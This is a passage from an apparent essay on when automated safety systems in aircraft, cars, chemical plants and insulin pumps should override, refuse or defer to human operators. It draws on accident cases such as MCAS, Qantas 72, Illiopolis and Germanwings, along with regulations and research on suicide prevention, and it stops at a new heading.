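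LeClair and colleagues expect regulators to accept less redundancy in such emergency functions, because a catastrophe is likely without them. That reasoning is sound if the pilot is actually incapacitated. An autoland system that crashed once in twenty attempts would be far better than no pilot, but much worse than leaving two capable pilots to fly.

Autoland's first real emergency, over Colorado in December 2025, was a case of that second kind, since both pilots of the King Air were conscious. Their company, Buffalo River Aviation, said they left the system on because they were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains, they did not know why the cabin had lost pressure, and the system could only be fully on or fully off. They monitored it and were ready to take over if it malfunctioned.

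The false inference was harmless partly because the crew could have cancelled the takeover at once. Designers can accept more mistakes from an automatic trigger if an alert operator can easily reverse them. But lack of oxygen often makes people confident as well as confused, so a pilot without a mask might cancel the takeover too. A less rigid design could have let this crew handle the radio while the software kept flying, and they could then have corrected the message that they were incapacitated.

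### When a driver stops responding

A car has a simpler safe state than an aircraft because it can stop. When its sensors indicate that the driver is asleep, ill or otherwise unresponsive, it typically sounds an alarm and may brake in short jolts to wake the driver. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car slows down, switches on its hazard lights and stops. Some versions of Volkswagen's Emergency Assist move the car to the outermost lane before stopping.

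Three United Nations regulations cover this:

- Regulation No. 79, on steering, allows a car to steer itself to a safe stop when the driver is unresponsive. The stopping place may be the hard shoulder, the slowest lane or the lane the car is already in.
- Regulation No. 171 covers systems that steer and control speed while the driver remains responsible. They must warn an inattentive driver with increasing urgency, and bring the car to a stop if the driver still does not respond.
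- Regulation No. 157 covers cars that drive themselves within a motorway lane. The car must ask the driver to take over, and make the request more urgent within 4 seconds. If the driver does not respond, it normally waits at least 10 seconds from the first request before it begins to stop. It should brake no harder than 4 metres per second every second.

At 110 km/h, a car following the third rule covers 306 metres in those 10 seconds and another 117 metres while braking at the maximum rate. It has to drive itself safely for more than 400 metres after it first prompts the driver to take over. A system that switched off when the driver failed to respond would leave nobody in control for that distance.

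The United States does not apply these regulations. After a crash in California in October 2026, the driver of a Tesla said he had been asleep. His statement doesn't establish what caused the crash, whether the car was steering itself, or whether it tried to wake him. If he was asleep, he can't report which alarms sounded, so investigators would need the car's record of which functions were on, what its cabin camera detected, and when it gave each alert.

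### Stopping in the lane or reaching the shoulder

Stopping in the lane is the simplest manoeuvre, but it leaves the car in the worst place. If a motorway lane carries 1,500 vehicles an hour, one arrives every 2.4 seconds. If help takes ten minutes to arrive, 250 drivers have to notice the stationary car and avoid it.

Reaching the shoulder removes most of this danger but requires lane changes. Suppose the chance of a collision is 2% for a car waiting in its lane and 0.2% for one waiting on the shoulder. Each sideways move adds 0.3% if the sensors work, or 1% if a rear sensor is faulty. With these invented figures, the total risks are:

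| Response | Sensors working | Rear sensor faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in the lane | 2% | 2% |
| Reach the shoulder from the nearest lane | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| Reach the shoulder from the fourth lane | 1.4% | 4.2% |

The shoulder is better in every case except the last, so a single rule for all cars would be wrong for some of them. A car that is working well could also drive slowly to the next exit. That suits a sleeping driver better than one whose heart has stopped, who needs a place that an ambulance can reach quickly.

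Regulation No. 157 originally required the car to stay in its lane, but amendments that took effect in 2023 allow lane changes, including during the final stop. But cars that can only stay in their lane still meet the rules, and their drivers will have to rely on other people noticing them.

### Taking over from a driver who is awake

*Designing a Guardian Angel*, a 2018 paper by Steffen Maurer and co-authors, proposed letting an automated car override a driver whose action would cause an accident. In this harder case, the driver is awake and actively steering, as in Inagaki and Sheridan's lane-change experiments.

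Since then, regulators have accepted only narrow versions of the idea, such as emergency braking and pedal-error control. Neither gives the car general authority to replace the driver's judgement. Later research has also been cautious. For example, the overtaking assistant in *You Shall Not Pass* only warned drivers.

The F-16's Auto GCAS suggests why the narrow versions came first. It can wait until almost any pilot would agree that a crash is coming, because the ground does not move. An oncoming driver may brake or swerve, so a car that waits for the same certainty will often act too late. If it acts sooner, it will more often take control from a driver who had judged the traffic correctly.

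### Giving control back to someone who may be impaired

On 4 April 2018 a pilot in the Thunderbirds, the US Air Force's display team, lost consciousness after pulling 8.56 g. The *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* found that he made no deliberate control inputs for about five seconds. He began to move the controls about one second before the F-16 hit the ground, as he passed from "absolute" to "relative" incapacitation. People in relative incapacitation are awake but may remain confused for several seconds.

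The first movement of a stick or steering wheel is evidence that someone is awake, but poor evidence that they can judge what they are doing. A machine that gives up control at the first touch may therefore give it to someone who can't yet use it safely.

LeClair and colleagues list three ways to end a takeover in a light aircraft. The autopilot can keep flying until the pilot disconnects it, disconnect itself and return control, or go back to what it was doing before. The first is best when the pilot may have been incapacitated, because it does not assume that the pilot has recovered. Auto GCAS can return control to a dazed fighter pilot sooner, since it keeps calculating and should act again if the aircraft starts another dangerous dive.

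For a car or light aircraft, a designer could use these steps:

1. Finish the manoeuvre. The aircraft should be level and clear of terrain, or the car stopped or steady in its lane, before anyone else takes control.
2. Explain what happened. A driver who wakes on the shoulder may not remember stopping, and needs to hear something like "You did not respond for 40 seconds, so the car stopped."
3. Require a deliberate request, such as holding a button for two seconds. A slumped arm or a startled grab at the wheel should not count.
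4. Check understanding as well as reactions. A pilot could select the current altitude from three options. Pressing a flashing light proves much less, because a drunk or oxygen-starved person may still manage it.
5. Return control in stages where possible. The pilot might first choose a heading for the autopilot to follow, and take the control wheel only after choosing sensibly.
6. Watch more closely afterwards. Someone who has just been unconscious is more likely to lose consciousness again, so the machine should take over on weaker evidence than before.

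If the operator fails a check, the machine should stay in its safe state or continue towards one.

These checks would be dangerous if the machine were failing. A pilot who sees Autoland steering towards a hill needs control immediately and has no time to answer questions about altitude. The disconnect button should therefore work at once near the ground or after a detected fault. At a safe height, with the software working normally, a check lasting a few seconds is worth the delay to catch a pilot who is short of oxygen.

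A stopped car can wait much longer before giving control back. Regulation No. 157 requires a manual input before the car moves off again, but a dazed driver can provide one by pressing the accelerator. The car could instead stay parked for several minutes and then repeat its checks. A driver who passes may still be unfit to drive after a seizure or a faint, and no camera or reaction test can rule that out, so the car should advise them to let someone else drive.

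## Letting the operator overrule the machine

A disconnect button lets a pilot stop faulty software before it flies the aircraft into a hill. In a chemical plant, a similar control can let a worker open a valve that an interlock is rightly holding shut. Designers have to prevent both kinds of accident. Making a protection easier to overrule reduces the risk that operators cannot stop a faulty machine, but increases the risk that they bypass one that is working correctly.

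Three aircraft cases illustrate the first danger. In each, fixed-rule software received false angle-of-attack readings and responded largely as its designers had specified.

### One faulty sensor on the 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX has a function called MCAS, which lowers the nose when the angle of attack gets too high while the flaps are retracted. It does this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The original design used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors.

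On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Jakarta with a left sensor that read about 21° higher than the right one. *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), by KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigator, describes the flight second by second. The crew wanted to hold 5,000 feet, but MCAS kept moving the stabiliser to push the nose down. The captain kept interrupting it with the electric trim switch on the control wheel, which moves the stabiliser back, but MCAS could start again about five seconds after he released the switch. It activated 21 times in just over five minutes.

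The captain then handed control to the first officer without explaining how much trimming the aircraft needed. Over the next minute, MCAS trimmed the nose down for about 23 seconds in total, while the first officer trimmed it up for about 10. He also pulled on the control column with up to 103 pounds of force, but it was not enough. The aircraft hit the sea, and all 189 people on board died.

On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column stopped the automatic trim from lowering the nose. Boeing disabled this for MCAS, because MCAS had to work while a pilot was pulling back. As a result, a pilot's instinctive pull on the column no longer overruled the automatic trim when MCAS was lowering the nose.

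Two switches beside the throttles would still have cut power to the electric trim. Another crew had used them on the same aircraft the previous evening and landed safely. The accident crew apparently didn't know about that flight's problems, and their manuals and training had not mentioned MCAS. The cockpit warnings concerned airspeed and altitude rather than the trim, so the first officer spent much of the flight finding and reading a checklist for unreliable airspeed. A message that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed would have been more useful, but a software error limited it to aircraft with an optional indicator, which Lion Air had not chosen.

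Overruling the machine has to leave the operator with controls that still work, so knowing about the switches may not be enough. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew with the same kind of fault used them to turn off the electric trim, but the aircraft was flying so fast that the pilots could not turn the stabiliser by hand. They switched the electric trim back on, MCAS activated again, and all 157 people on board died.

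According to Boeing, the redesigned MCAS turns on only if both sensors agree. It responds only once to a false reading, and the pilot can always overcome it with the control column. Boeing also revised the manuals and training. Comparing the sensors would have kept MCAS off for the whole Lion Air flight.

### Two dives on Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 with 315 people on board was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia. The crew had ordered only level flight. One of the three units that supply air data to the flight control computers began to send brief false values, or spikes, including some for the angle of attack.

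*In-flight upset* (2011), by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, explains how the spikes got past the computers. The computers compared three readings of the angle of attack and normally used the average of the first two. If one of those two suddenly differed from the other readings, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This worked well for single spikes but could not handle spikes that came 1.2 seconds apart.

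Two minutes after the fault began, the computers commanded the nose down. The command lasted less than two seconds, and the aircraft lost 650 feet. Nearly everyone who was not strapped in hit the ceiling. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously. The captain later said he had pulled back on the sidestick at once but that the aircraft did not respond at first. A milder dive followed less than three minutes later. The crew diverted to Learmonth, the nearest suitable airport, and landed 50 minutes after the first dive.

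Pilots could not have prevented most of these injuries by overruling the software, because two seconds is too short to recognise and counter a false command. The protection had to come from the software itself, which Airbus redesigned. One possible fix is to use the middle of the three readings. If they are 2°, 2.1° and 50°, the software uses 2.1°, so a spike from a single unit has almost no effect.

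The ATSB found that this weakness had caused only one such accident in more than 28 million flight hours, which was within the limit regulators allow for a hazardous failure. Engineers had reviewed, tested and simulated the system without finding the weakness. Designers cannot rely on testing to remove every false intervention, so they need to limit how violent these interventions can be.

### Frozen sensors near Bilbao

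Using the middle of three sensor readings fails if two sensors go wrong together. On 5 November 2014, a Lufthansa A321 with 109 people on board was climbing from Bilbao when two of its three angle-of-attack sensors froze, at 4.2° and 4.6°. The German investigator BFU (2015) reports that the computers later rejected the third sensor, the only one still working, because it disagreed with the others.

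The fault had no effect for several minutes. But the angle at which Airbus's stall protection takes effect falls as the aircraft approaches the speed of sound. At 67.5% of that speed, the threshold had dropped to 4.2°, slightly below the angle calculated from the frozen sensors. The co-pilot disconnected the autopilot, and the protection lowered the nose. He pulled the sidestick up to three-quarters of the way back, but the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet a minute. The commander took over, pulled fully back and levelled off at about 27,000 feet, after losing about 4,000 feet.

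Pulling worked because a full pull commands the maximum angle of attack, which was then 5.8°. The frozen sensors indicated only about 4.5°, so the computers raised the nose. At higher speeds the maximum is lower, and if it falls below the frozen reading, even a full pull may not stop the descent. At 79% of the speed of sound, the commander already had to hold the stick about two-thirds of the way back to fly level.

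The crew took 55 minutes to end the fault. They found no checklist for it and exchanged text messages with technicians on the ground. At the technicians' suggestion, they switched off the air-data unit connected to the working sensor, which changed nothing. After more messages, they switched off a unit connected to a frozen sensor. The aircraft entered alternate law, the stall protection stopped, and the commander could let go of the stick.

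A month later, Airbus issued a provisional emergency procedure that told crews to switch off two of the three units. EASA made it compulsory the next day. Crews no longer have to find out which sensors have frozen, because switching off any two disables the protection. They then have to avoid a stall themselves, which is a reasonable trade for regaining control.

Better software could have spotted the fault before the dive, because both readings stayed constant for more than six minutes and a sensor vane in moving air is never perfectly still. Engineers could also compare the sensors with an estimate of the angle based on airspeed, weight and load, because three vanes of the same design, flying through the same rain and cold, are not fully independent.

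### Cars that brake for no reason

A false intervention in a car is usually less dangerous than one in an aircraft, and the driver can often end it more easily. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) closed a four-year investigation into 695,000 Teslas whose cruise control or Autopilot could slow the car with nothing ahead. Owners of about 25,900 of these cars (3.7%) complained. Typically, the car lost 10 to 20 mph within three seconds, often on a sunny road with shadows.

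NHTSA identified no collisions. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator, which immediately overrode the braking. Tesla also updated its software in early 2022, and NHTSA received only three reports in the first half of 2026. The agency closed the case without ruling out a defect.

Automatic emergency braking is a separate system that brakes harder. NHTSA's investigation of the Honda CR-V and Accord counted 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that may be related to false emergency braking. Another investigation, of the Honda Insight and Passport, began with three reported crashes and eight injuries, according to NHTSA. These are mostly owners' allegations, and a driver hit from behind may not know why the car braked.

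Owners also had trouble proving that anything was wrong. Many told NHTSA that dealers could not reproduce the braking or called it normal. In April 2026, Honda won a jury trial against owners and said the evidence showed that their claims did not reflect how the system commonly performs (Miami Herald, 2026). Three months later, Honda's recalls manager told dealers that programming issues could cause unexpected deceleration in certain 2018–2020 Accords and 2017–2019 CR-Vs, and announced new software (Blank, *Product Update*, 2026).

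The Miami Herald adds that drivers could turn Honda's system off with a button. This bypass also removes the braking that would prevent a real collision. Pressing the accelerator overrides a single intervention and leaves the system on for the next danger. United Nations rules require that drivers have a way to interrupt emergency braking, and allow any positive action that indicates the driver is aware of the emergency, such as flooring the accelerator. At parking speeds, though, flooring the accelerator may be a pedal error, so the car should accept it less readily as an override.

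On 24 November 2026, the American regulator NHTSA proposed in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* to move the main deadline for its emergency-braking standard from September 2029 to September 2031. It also asked for data on false braking and its dangers. Current systems still struggle to avoid collisions at high speed and in poor light, and making them more sensitive could cause more false braking.

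### A working interlock at Illiopolis

On 23 April 2004, an explosion at the Formosa Plastics factory in Illiopolis, Illinois, killed five workers and seriously injured three. The factory made PVC from vinyl chloride, a highly flammable chemical, in heated and pressurised reactors. The worker at the valve died, so the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Vinyl Chloride Monomer Explosion* (2007) relies on interviews and the positions of the equipment. It gives this as the most likely sequence:

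1. A worker who was cleaning reactor D306 went to the lower floor to drain out the water.
2. The worker went by mistake to D310, which had the same position in another group of four reactors. D310 was full and running.
3. An interlock kept D310's bottom valve shut because the pressure was above 10 pounds per square inch. Plant staff estimated it at about 70.
4. The worker probably thought that the valve was faulty, and used an emergency bypass without asking permission or telling anyone.
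5. The reactor emptied into the building, and the vapour exploded within about five minutes.

The interlock did not indicate why it kept the valve shut, and a broken valve would have stayed shut too. The pressure readings were on the floor above, and workers on the lower floor did not normally carry radios. A sign at the valve reading "D310 running, 70 psi" might have exposed the mistake, but the worker had apparently already overlooked the reactor number on the panel and might have overlooked the sign too.

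The bypass had a legitimate purpose. If a reactor overheated, operators could open its bottom valve under pressure and connect it to an empty reactor to avoid venting vinyl chloride into the air. Under the rule that Slavkovik and colleagues propose for refusals that protect others, nobody could have overridden the interlock even in that emergency. A narrower permission would have been better. The emergency procedure used the bottom valve and a transfer valve, but the explosion happened because the worker had also opened the drain. A separate interlock could have kept the drain shut under pressure without obstructing the emergency transfer.

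Nobody else could see that the worker had bypassed the interlock. Operators on the upper floor probably assumed a malfunction and stayed directly above the vapour to relieve the pressure. If the bypass had set off an alarm, they might have known to leave.

In 1992, a hazard review recommended that the bypass require a supervisor's key and that a supervisor witness each use, but the factory's owners did neither. In February 2004, another operator bypassed the same interlock without permission and caused a smaller release. Managers set a deadline of 1 April for a new design but could not agree on one, and the explosion happened 22 days after the deadline.

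Another Formosa factory, in Delaware City, did use locks. Each bottom valve had two, and the cleaning operator and the control room operator each held a key. In May 2005, the control room operator handed over the second key, and the cleaning operator went to the wrong reactor and unlocked both valves. About 2,500 pounds of vinyl chloride escaped. The control room operator had agreed to the right action but never saw which reactor it was carried out on. A second person has to check the detail that the first may have got wrong, which here was the reactor number.

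### Guards that slow the work

Workers also bypass protections deliberately, and some do it every day. In a survey of safety specialists published in 2006, the HVBG, then a federation of German accident insurers, estimated that workers permanently or occasionally bypassed about 37% of the protective devices on metalworking machines. It also estimated that this contributed to about a quarter of machine accidents.

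These figures are specialists' estimates, and workers may hide bypasses from inspectors. Many machine accidents involve dangers that no guard covers, so the lower share for accidents doesn't mean bypassing is safe. But the survey suggests bypassing is too common to blame on a few reckless people.

Operators often bypass guards to save time. If an interlocked guard stops a machine whenever it opens, and each stop and restart takes two minutes, a worker who has to clear scraps 15 times in a shift loses half an hour. A worker who also has a quota will probably soon bypass the guard. A slow-running mode for clearing scraps would remove most of the reason to do so. ISO 14119, the international standard on interlocks for guards, tells designers to consider why someone would want to defeat one.

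### What an operator's insistence proves

An operator's insistence is some evidence that the machine is wrong. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the machine is wrong in general.

Suppose an interlock blocks 10,000 orders, and 1% of them are blocked wrongly because of a faulty sensor. Operators insist on 90% of the wrongly blocked orders and 5% of the correctly blocked ones. They are then right to insist in 90 cases and wrong in 495, so the block was correct in about 85% of the cases where an operator insisted.

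The lane-change detector described earlier was much less reliable, since 91% of the orders it flagged were safe. If drivers protest at the same rates, 10,000 flagged orders produce 8,190 justified protests and 45 mistaken ones, so the driver is right in over 99% of disputes. A car with such a detector should give way to a driver who insists, but insistence alone should not override a very reliable interlock.

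Both calculations assume that operators can usually tell when the machine is right. The worker at Illiopolis probably could not, because the pressure reading was upstairs. Operators who lack the relevant fact will insist as often when the machine is right as when it is wrong, so their insistence is not evidence that it is wrong. The machine should tell them the fact before it gives any weight to their answer.

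### Features of a good overrule

The accidents suggest seven features:

- Independent sensors. An intervention should rest on measurements that a single fault cannot corrupt. If they disagree, the machine should tell the operator and reduce its own authority.
- A simple, known action. The operator should be able to use a control that is already in hand, and should have practised it. Searching for a checklist takes too long in a dive.
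- A stated reason. The machine should name the measurement behind its refusal, so that the operator can compare it with what they see.
- Limited duration. An overrule should last as long as the problem but no longer. Five seconds was far too short for the Lion Air captain, while a guard can remain bypassed for years.
- A second person where others are at risk. This suits a chemical plant, where there is usually time to wait. A driver whose car brakes on a motorway cannot consult anyone.
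- Automatic restoration. The protection should come back when the need for the overrule has passed, because operators forget. But it should first check that its sensors are working, or it will repeat the false intervention.
- A record. It should include the sensor readings, the order, the reason given and the time of each overrule. Engineers can then find limits that are wrong, and managers can find people who exceed them habitually.

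The table gives the feature that would probably have made the most difference in each case.

| Case | Feature | What it would have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Lion Air | An overrule that lasts | The captain's first correction would have ended the struggle |
| Qantas | Independent sensors, properly compared | The computers would have ignored the spikes |
| Lufthansa | A simple, known action | The crew could have disabled the protection in a minute or two |
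| Honda | A record | Dealers could have checked complaints that they could not reproduce |
| Illiopolis | A stated reason | The worker might have realised that it was the wrong reactor |
| Delaware City | A second person at the valve | Someone else could have read the reactor number |
| Bypassed machine guards | Automatic restoration | The next worker would have had a working guard |

Restoring protection automatically needs particular care around machines with moving parts. If a guard's interlock turns back on while someone is reaching inside, it should stop the machine and keep it stopped. It must never restart the machine by itself.

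### What the rules require

IEC 61511 is the international standard for automatic safety systems in process plants such as the one at Illiopolis, though its first edition appeared in 2003, long after that plant opened. It requires a plant to specify in advance how staff will apply and remove a bypass, to protect the bypass from unauthorised use, and to set a maximum duration. Staff must authorise and log each bypass, and operators must know when one is active. The plant may keep running during a bypass only if a hazard analysis has found that other measures reduce the risk enough.

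The Illiopolis bypass would have failed most of these requirements, since anyone could use it without anyone else detecting it. After the explosion, three other Formosa plants began to require a manager's signature, alternative safeguards and a review every 24 hours for a bypass. The Chemical Safety Board thinks such a policy, combined with physical control of the bypass, would probably have prevented the explosion.

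IEC 61511 also normally requires a manual way to trigger the safety action, independent of the automatic logic. After a shutdown, the system normally stays in its safe state until someone resets it. An operator can therefore shut the plant down immediately but needs permission to remove a protection. This asymmetry works where stopping is safe, but not in flight, where a pilot may need to disable a protection immediately.

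The EU Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) covers factory machines, cranes and many robots, but not airliners or ordinary cars. It is due to replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Guards must not be easy to bypass and should obstruct the work as little as possible. Larger lifting machines need devices that warn the driver of an overload and prevent dangerous movements.

If a machine has to run with a guard open, for example during setting-up, the regulation requires a special mode that a selector can lock in place. In this mode:

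- All other operating modes are off.
- Dangerous parts move only while the operator keeps holding a control.
- They move only under conditions of reduced risk, such as low speed.
- Nothing the operator does to the machine's sensors, on purpose or by accident, can start a dangerous movement.

If a machine cannot meet all four conditions, the selector must activate other protection for the person working there. This mode lets the worker lawfully do the job that would otherwise tempt them to bypass the guard, and the movement stops when they release the control.

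The regulation also covers machines whose behaviour changes through learning or that work with some autonomy. People must be able to correct such a machine at all times to keep it safe. Software that performs a safety function must record data about its safety-related decisions, and manufacturers must keep these data for a year. Such records would help settle disputes like the one over Honda's brakes. But the regulation does not specify how quickly a correction must work or who must be able to make it. A software update from the manufacturer a week later might count as a correction, but it would not help a worker whom the machine is pressing against a wall. That worker depends on the emergency stop, which the regulation requires on most machines and which must work in every mode.

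## Deliberate self-harm and calling for help

An operator's insistence is evidence about the danger only if the operator wants to stay safe. Someone who intends to die may insist just as firmly, and a better explanation of the danger won't change their mind. The machine then has to keep refusing for longer, and it usually has to involve other people.

### Why intended self-harm differs from accepted risk

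A suicidal operator intends to be injured, whereas the lone adult at the flooded road wants to reach the other side and would be glad to arrive unhurt. Suicidal crises are often short and can distort judgement badly, so the fact that the operator knows exactly what the order will do is a weaker reason to leave them alone than it may seem.

Eberhard Deisenhammer and colleagues (2009) interviewed 82 patients soon after a suicide attempt. Nearly half said that ten minutes or less had passed between the thought of suicide and the attempt. Richard Seiden's *Where Are They Now?* (1978) followed up 515 people who had been stopped from jumping off the Golden Gate Bridge, and found that about 94% were still alive or had died of natural causes. Some of them may have been less determined than those who weren't stopped, but the figure is still hard to reconcile with the belief that a suicidal person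 will always find another way.

Research on means restriction tests that belief more directly. Jane Pirkis and colleagues (2013) pooled studies of barriers at bridges and similar sites. Deaths fell by 86% at those sites and rose by 44% at nearby ones. Across the cities as a whole, deaths of this kind still fell by 28%, so although some people went elsewhere, many did not.

In *Fatal Freedom* (1999), the psychiatrist Thomas Szasz argued that suicide is a competent person's own decision and that doctors and the state should not prevent it by force. His argument is strongest against locking people up or treating them against their will. A car that refuses to injure its driver does neither and only withholds its own help. Even laws that permit assisted dying require more than a clear request. Oregon's requires a terminal illness, confirmation by two doctors that the patient is capable of deciding,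 and normally two spoken requests at least 15 days apart. No car or insulin pump can make such an assessment in the minute before an order takes effect. Feinberg's standard of voluntariness, which rises when the harm is irrevocable, also supports requiring more than a clear request.

A machine should refuse an order when it has good evidence that the operator intends to die. The order alone is rarely good evidence, because a reckless driver may give the same order as a suicidal one. A machine that can talk could ask whether the operator is thinking about suicide. Tommaso Dazzi and colleagues (2014) reviewed studies of whether asking people about suicide leads to suicidal thoughts, and found no significant increase. People asked the questions in those studies, so the finding may not fully apply when a machine asks. The machine can also offer to connect the operator to a crisis line, such as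 988 in the United States and Canada or the Samaritans on 116 123 in Britain and Ireland.

### An autopilot that obeyed

On 24 March 2015, the co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525 waited until he was alone in the cockpit and set the autopilot to descend into the French Alps. All 150 people on the A320 died. The *Final Report* (2016) by the BEA, the French accident investigator, concludes that he acted deliberately to take his own life and had a mental disorder with psychotic symptoms.

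The descent lasted about ten minutes and was steady and controlled, so envelope protection had nothing to correct. The autopilot stayed engaged to the end. The terrain warning system could sound an alarm in the cockpit but could not move the controls. Its warnings began only 25 seconds before the impact, according to BEA's *Accident Airbus A320 registered D-AIPX operated by Germanwings on 24 March 2015* (2016), a presentation of the findings.

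In DW's *Germanwings crash* (2015), the aviation consultant Heinrich Grossbongardt explained that an autopilot holds the speed and altitude that the pilots enter, and that warnings go only to the pilots because only they can assess the situation. They may be flying towards one danger to avoid another. Engineers could have built a system that intervened, since Auto GCAS was already pulling F-16s away from the ground, but airliner designers had chosen to leave the decision with the crew.

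Many people noticed that something was wrong. A controller asked about the aircraft's altitude more than seven minutes before impact. Controllers called the flight eleven times on three frequencies, the French air defence system called three times, and people outside the cockpit door called on the interphone, knocked and finally tried to break in. The door held because its designers had built it to keep attackers out. These people would have learned little from an automatic alert that they did not already suspect, and none of them had any means to act on it.

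The operator also endangered 149 other people on board. Arguments about a competent adult's right to choose death don't apply when the operator is carrying passengers, so the case for refusing the order is far stronger than for a lone driver.

### What the investigators recommended

The BEA's eleven recommendations covered checks on pilots with a history of mental illness, data on incapacitation in flight, the finances of pilots who lose their licence, flying while taking antidepressants, medical confidentiality, and support from other pilots. None concerned automation or control from the ground.

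The co-pilot had seen several doctors in the months before the crash. One recommended psychiatric hospital treatment two weeks before the crash. None of the doctors told the authorities, and he hid some of his sick notes from the airline. Under German law, doctors could face up to a year in prison for breaching confidentiality. The law made an exception for imminent danger but did not define the term. The BEA asked the World Health Organization and the European Commission for clear rules requiring doctors to report patients whose health is very likely to affect public safety, and protecting doctors from legal risk when they do.

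The investigators considered several cockpit door designs that would let the crew open the door from outside, but recommended none because they judged an attack from the cabin to be the greater threat. They also had reservations about requiring two people in the cockpit at all times. A second person might interrupt a suicidal pilot or open the door, but pilots had deliberately crashed aircraft with a colleague beside them, and letting another person into the cockpit could itself be a security risk.

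Concentrating on medicine makes sense because it gives people months to intervene. But it also means that if every check before the flight fails, an aircraft will carry out the pilot's commands, as one did in 2015.

### Taking control from the ground

Three weeks after the Germanwings crash, the head of Germany's air traffic control agency, Klaus Dieter Scheurle, suggested reconsidering systems that would let staff on the ground take over an aircraft in an emergency. Associated Press' *Germanwings crash could prompt remote override tech review* (2015) reports that he thought such a system for passenger jets could take a decade to develop.

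Hamilton (2015), in *Pontifications*, accepts that the technology is feasible but doubts that anyone on the ground could use it well. Controllers would also observe radio silence and a fast descent if the cabin had lost pressure and the pilots were too busy to talk. It took a day or more to establish what had happened on Flight 9525, but a ground pilot would have had only eight to ten minutes. If the ground pilot guessed wrong, two crews would be giving the aircraft opposite commands. With thousands of aircraft in the air, the airline industry would also need people on duty who were qualified on every type.

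Security is a worse problem. A link that can take control from any pilot would be worth attacking, and a successful attacker could reach many aircraft at once. SpaceDaily's *Keeping Hijacked Planes At Bay* reports the same objection from Edward Lee, a Berkeley computer scientist, who pointed out that people can jam or hack radio links and that terrorists might seize a control centre.

A narrower power would be easier to defend. Suppose the ground could send only one order, to level off at a safe height until someone re-established contact. An attacker could do less with it, and a controller wouldn't have to fly the aircraft. But it would still be dangerous for a crew with smoke in the cabin who needed to get down quickly.

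### Soft Walls

Lee's own proposal, Soft Walls, needed no radio link. He designed it after the attacks of 11 September 2001 so that an onboard system would keep the aircraft out of forbidden airspace. FlightGlobal reported that Boeing's research division was working on it with the University of California, and that the aircraft would carry a database of the forbidden zones.

If a pilot banked left towards a no-fly zone, the software would begin to bank the aircraft right. According to Salon's *A no-fly zone for terrorism* (2001), the resistance would feel like turbulence at first, and the pilot could push against it. Closer to the zone, the aircraft would stop turning that way whatever the pilot did. Nobody on board could switch the software off, and Lee argued in a white paper that the surest approach was to "prohibit override in any form".

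The objections in the same article are good ones:

- Emergencies. Lee replied that no emergency justifies landing on Fifth Avenue, but in 2009 Flight 1549 ditched in the Hudson right beside Manhattan. A wall far enough out to keep a jet from the towers might have kept that one from the river.
- Side effects. Lee conceded that the software might increase engine power to steer clear of a zone while the pilot was trying to starve an engine fire of fuel.
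- Position errors. GPS can be jammed. If the walls vanish without it, anyone with a jammer can remove them. If the aircraft relies on its gyroscopes instead, its estimate drifts and the walls drift with it.
- Politics. Somebody has to choose the zones, and a neighbourhood left outside them becomes a place where a crippled aircraft may still come down.

One pilot told Salon that he could accept software that prevents a stall but not software that takes over navigation. The distinction is reasonable because a stall is almost never useful, while a pilot may have a good reason to fly almost anywhere.

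To help prevent the 2015 Germanwings crash, Soft Walls would also have needed terrain in its database, because a version that protected only cities would not have kept the plane away from the Alps.

### A newer filter, and its error budget

The control problem is now much closer to a solution. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a fixed-rule filter called Guardrails on a modified F-16. It can enforce altitude floors, geofences and load limits, and it works in three steps:

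1. Like Auto GCAS, the software predicts the path of a backup manoeuvre started now, such as a return to level flight.
2. It finds the smallest margin to any limit along that path, and checks that the path ends in a state the aircraft can hold safely. The smaller of these two margins measures how safe the present moment is.
3. As the margin shrinks, the software raises a number, λ, from 0 to 1. At 0 the pilot's command passes unchanged, and at 1 the backup manoeuvre replaces it. In between, the aircraft receives a blend.

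If the blend is proportional and λ is 0.5, a pilot's request for 0 g and a backup request for 2 g produce 1 g. The pilot loses authority gradually, and only near a limit.

The team ran fourteen test scenarios over five flights. The pilot deliberately tried to break the limits, but the limits held every time. This is good evidence that software can smoothly resist a determined pilot, though it doesn't show where the limits should be or what happens when the position data are wrong.

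An airliner designed to refuse a pilot's dangerous commands would also have to take over by mistake very rarely. Suppose one flight in 100 million ends in a deliberate crash, and one false takeover in 1,000 causes an accident just as bad. A system that stopped every deliberate crash would then prevent more accidents than it caused only if it made fewer than one false takeover per 100,000 flights. The light-aircraft system described earlier falls far short of that standard. An airliner version could use runway positions to do far better, and it would also prevent accidental collisions with terrain, which are more common than deliberate ones and a stronger reason to build it.

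Air India Flight 171 shouldn't be used as evidence for either side of this argument. The Boeing 787 crashed after take-off from Ahmedabad on 12 June 2025, killing 260 people. A preliminary report found that both engines' fuel switches had moved to "cutoff" but did not establish why. Xinhua's *Indian gov't says no defects found in fuel switch* (2026) reports that investigators had found no fault in the switches' locking mechanism by July, but this is not evidence of anyone's intent. *'Ahmedabad Air India crash probe in final stages': Centre tells SC* (Mohanty, 2026) reports that the government told India's Supreme Court on 18 November that the investigation was nearly finished. The final report was not yet public.

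### Insulin pumps

Depression is more common among people with diabetes than in the general population, and some people use insulin to harm themselves. Reliable counts of these cases are lacking, partly because clinicians do not always ask whether an episode of low blood sugar was intentional.

Dose limits that the user can change offer little protection, and nobody can take the insulin away entirely because the user needs it to live. Clinicians therefore mostly propose safeguards around the pump. They recommend routine screening for depression and diabetes distress, and asking directly about self-harm after any unexplained severe episode. For a patient at risk, the diabetes and mental-health teams can agree on a plan. A relative or nurse might keep the spare supplies, a clinician might control the settings for a while, and someone the patient trusts might monitor the glucose readings remotely.

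Automatically taking the pump away from anyone who admits to suicidal thoughts would be a mistake. Many users depend on it for good control, and those who expect to lose it will keep quiet about such thoughts.

### Whom to tell

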